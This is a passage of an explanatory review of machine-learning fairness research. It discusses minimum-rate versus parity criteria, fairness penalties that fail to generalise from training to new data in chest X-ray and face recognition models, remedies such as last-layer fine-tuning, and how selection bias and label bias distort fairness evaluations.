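Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. If the minimum true positive rate is 90%, only method 1 in the screening example meets it, and finding fewer sick people in group A doesn't help a method meet it. They enforce the minimum with a separate threshold for each group, and the hospital usually has to accept more false alarms.

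The main reply is that some decisions require parity itself. An employer with 100 interviews to offer cannot invite more women without inviting fewer men. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such losses because they object only to losses that are not needed to help another group. Their example is college sport, where men's teams have historically received far more money than most colleges could afford to give every team.

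Making some people worse off for the sake of equality can also serve as a protest. Benton County in Oregon once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry, and campaigners for same-sex marriage welcomed the decision. A developer could similarly make a product worse for its most profitable customers until the company improves it for everyone else.

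Others defend equal error rates on principle. Kuppler and colleagues see no obvious reason why some people should deserve or need a higher chance of an error than others. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite this argument and answer that it ignores the real harm of extra errors, such as missed cancers.

They also doubt that the arguments from scarcity and protest justify current practice, because developers rarely state what goal parity serves and a classifier has no information about how many places are available. However, the employer knows how many interviews it can offer. The case for parity is therefore much stronger for jobs and university places than for diagnosis, where finding one patient's cancer does not stop a doctor from finding another's.

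### Fair in training, unfair on new data

Cherepanova and colleagues tested whether fairness achieved in training carries over to new chest X-rays. They trained a 121-layer network on about 179,000 CheXpert images to detect five conditions, and measured the difference in AUC between men and women. They penalized differences between the groups in average loss, error rates or average score (disparate impact). Each penalty had two versions, one computed on the training images and the other on the validation images. The table shows the average gap in AUC, multiplied by 100.

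| Penalty | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Equal loss | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Equalized odds | 0.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Disparate impact | 0.4 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| Equal loss, on validation images | 0.4 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Equalized odds, on validation images | 0.3 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Disparate impact, on validation images | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.4 |

Under plain training, the average AUC was 0.95 on the training images but only 0.75 on the validation images, a sign of heavy overfitting. The gap between groups on the training images was already close to zero, so there was little for the penalties to reduce.

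Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that a penalty can make a network less fair than it would be without one. The test results are weak evidence for this, because the test set has only 234 images, about 105 of them from women, and only some of those show any given condition. On the roughly 45,000 validation images, the penalties computed on training data changed the gap by at most 0.4 points, so the safer conclusion is that these penalties had almost no effect.

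Computing the penalty on the validation images did not narrow the gap even on those images, so overfitting cannot fully explain the failure. The penalties also act on losses or average scores, not on the ranking that AUC measures.

Their face recognition results are clearer. They changed the training loss to push different women's vectors further apart. On new photographs of people in the training set, women's accuracy rose from 82.7% to 86.1%, and the gap between men and women fell from 6.3 points to 1.4. On photographs of 1,000 people who were not in the training set, women's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 85.7%, and the gap grew from 4.2 points to 8.1. A developer who tested only on new photographs of people in the training set would have missed this decline and chosen the wrong network.

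### Using held-out data without overfitting to it

Held-out data are no longer a fair test once a network has trained on them. A penalty computed on those data can adjust millions of weights, so the network can overfit to them too. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) instead uses the training data to set the weights and the validation data only to set how strongly each fairness constraint counts. With one or two constraints, only one or two numbers are fitted to the validation data, which leaves little room for overfitting.

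Another solution is to apply the penalty to fewer weights. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, first train a network without a penalty. They then freeze the earlier layers and train a new last layer with the penalty, on a small sample with equal numbers of every combination of group and label. For a yes-or-no task, the last layer of the ResNet-18 they used has about a thousand of the network's roughly 11 million weights.

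This can work only if plain training has already learned useful features for the worst-served group. Mao and colleagues checked this with a network that predicts whether people in CelebA are blond. It was 94.6% accurate on average, but only 26.8% accurate for the worst-served combination of sex and hair colour. They then cropped some of the training photographs to show only the hair, retrained just the last layer on 428 of these images, and tested the network on the rest. The lowest accuracy for any group was 86.3%. Images without faces or backgrounds are an easier test, but the result shows that the network had learned to recognise hair colour in every group.

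On full CelebA photographs, training only the last layer improved every fairness measure compared with penalising the whole network. It also reduced overfitting, narrowing the difference between training and test results. Combining the penalty with balanced sampling gave the best fairness, but the versions with a penalty were less accurate than those without.

Demographic parity can also fail to carry over to new data. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this on the COMPAS reoffending records by subtracting the demographic parity gap on training data from the gap on new data. The difference was clearest with few training examples, and some fairness penalties doubled the difference compared with plain training. A penalised network can still have the smaller gap on new data because its training gap is smaller.

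They also prove an upper limit on this difference. The limit grows with the amount of information that the trained weights hold about the training examples, and with

1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people in the two groups. With 500 people in each group, this sum is 0.0040. With 900 in one and 100 in the other, it is 0.0109, so the limit is about 2.7 times as high for the same amount of information. Adding people to the smaller group therefore lowers the limit more than adding them to the larger one.

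### Other groups and other populations

Narrowing the gap between some groups can widen it between others. In the X-ray experiment, the equal-loss penalty reduced the AUC gap between men and women from 8.8 points to 1.6 for one condition, consolidation, but differences between age groups grew. This result is also uncertain because the test set was small.

Cherepanova and colleagues found the same problem in face recognition, using a separate dataset labelled by race. The network trained to separate women more widely was less accurate than the plain network for all four racial groups. It lost 4.6 points on Asian faces, which the plain network already recognised least well, and 2.6 on Indian faces.

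A penalty can also overcorrect when the training data misrepresent the population. Suppose women in the training data score 0.2 lower than men on average, only because of selection bias. With the penalty, the network learns to raise scores for inputs typical of women by 0.2. In a population without this difference, women would then score 0.2 higher than men.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, produced this effect in simulated data. They removed some of one group's positive examples from the training data but not from the test data. Plain training disadvantaged that group, while a fairness penalty computed on the training data disadvantaged the other, and both errors grew as the selection became more skewed. Reweighting also overcorrected. *How to be fair?* (2024), however, finds that reweighting corrects this kind of selection bias, but not biased labels.

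Wick and colleagues computed the penalty on unlabelled examples from the population where the classifier would be used. This kept the groups' shares of positive predictions almost equal, however skewed the training data were. A hospital could in principle do the same with its own recent X-rays. It would need to know or predict each patient's group, but not the diagnosis. The test examples came from the same population as the unlabelled ones, so the experiment does not show what would happen at a hospital that supplied neither the training data nor the unlabelled X-rays.

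Evidence from real hospitals is more limited. Among the X-ray models Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested, those that encoded little demographic information were often the fairest at other hospitals. This may not hold if a disease looks different on another scanner, so each hospital still has to measure the results for its own patients.

### When the test labels are biased

All of these comparisons assume that the test labels are correct, but biased labels can make a fairer classifier look less accurate than it is.

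Wick and colleagues treated the recorded outcomes in the COMPAS data as the truth and selected people so that both groups had the same base rate. They then changed some labels to disadvantage one group and trained classifiers on the changed labels. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored against the changed labels but more accurate when scored against the original ones. Their advantage over plain training grew with the amount of label bias.

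The result depends on the groups having equal base rates. When Wick and colleagues kept the natural difference in base rates, fairness methods lowered accuracy at low levels of added label bias, even when it was measured against the original labels. They raised accuracy only when the added bias was severe.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) found a similar reversal without simulating the bias. It used a dataset of 856 school pupils that includes both their actual results and other people's predictions of those results. As networks trained on the predictions became fairer, they matched those predictions less closely but the actual results more closely. The methods with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the predictions did worse on the actual results, so a benchmark with biased labels can rank methods in the wrong order. However, the dataset is small, and the actual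 results may also contain some bias.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* offers recent evidence from deep networks that mark which pixels belong to an object, such as a face or a skin lesion. The study used 30,000 face photographs with hand-drawn outlines, shrank a chosen share of the women's outlines, and left the men's unchanged. It measured overlap as the number of pixels in both the predicted and the reference area, divided by the number in at least one of them.

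When the share of shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women in overlap with the biased outlines fell from 11.4 points to 10.0, but the gap in overlap with the correct outlines rose from 5.5 points to 17.0. The network had learned to draw women's faces too small, so its predictions matched the biased outlines better. Label bias also made the groups easier to tell apart in the representation, since the network had to distinguish women from men to reproduce the error.

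The next table compares remedies using the more reliable outlines. In the face data, half of the women's outlines were shrunken. In the skin data, half of the images of darker skin had outlines from annotators who drew loosely. The gap for the skin data is between lighter and darker skin.

| Method | Faces: average overlap | Faces: gap | Skin lesions: average overlap | Skin lesions: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
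| Plain training | 93.1% | 5.5 | 81.7% | 19.6 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 93.0% | 5.6 | 79.6% | 13.6 |
| Equalized odds penalty | 93.0% | 5.7 | 79.8% | 13.9 |
| MMD penalty | 92.8% | 6.3 | 80.0% | 13.0 |
| Adversary | 92.4% | 6.7 | 80.3% | 13.9 |
| Separate annotation styles | 96.8% | 0.5 | 86.0% | 7.0 |

Neither the penalties nor the adversary helped on faces. On skin lesions they narrowed the gap by about 6 points but lowered the average overlap. If the average counts both groups equally, the equalized odds penalty lowered overlap for lighter skin by about 5 points and raised it for darker skin by only 1, so most of the narrowing came from lower overlap for lighter skin.

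The method in the last row uses group information instead of suppressing it. During training, the network learns a separate adjustment for the way annotators outlined each group, and ignores the edges of the less reliable outlines. After training, it applies the more reliable group's adjustment to everyone. The developer has to know which group's labels are more reliable. If all the labels are biased, the method reproduces the bias.

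A developer can look for such bias without correct labels by training a network on part of the data and checking where its confident predictions disagree with the labels on the rest. When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, this check found a suspected error rate of 15.0% for women and about 3% for men. The signal weakened when all of the women's outlines were shrunk, because the network had learned the error. In that case, only independently checked labels could confirm the bias.
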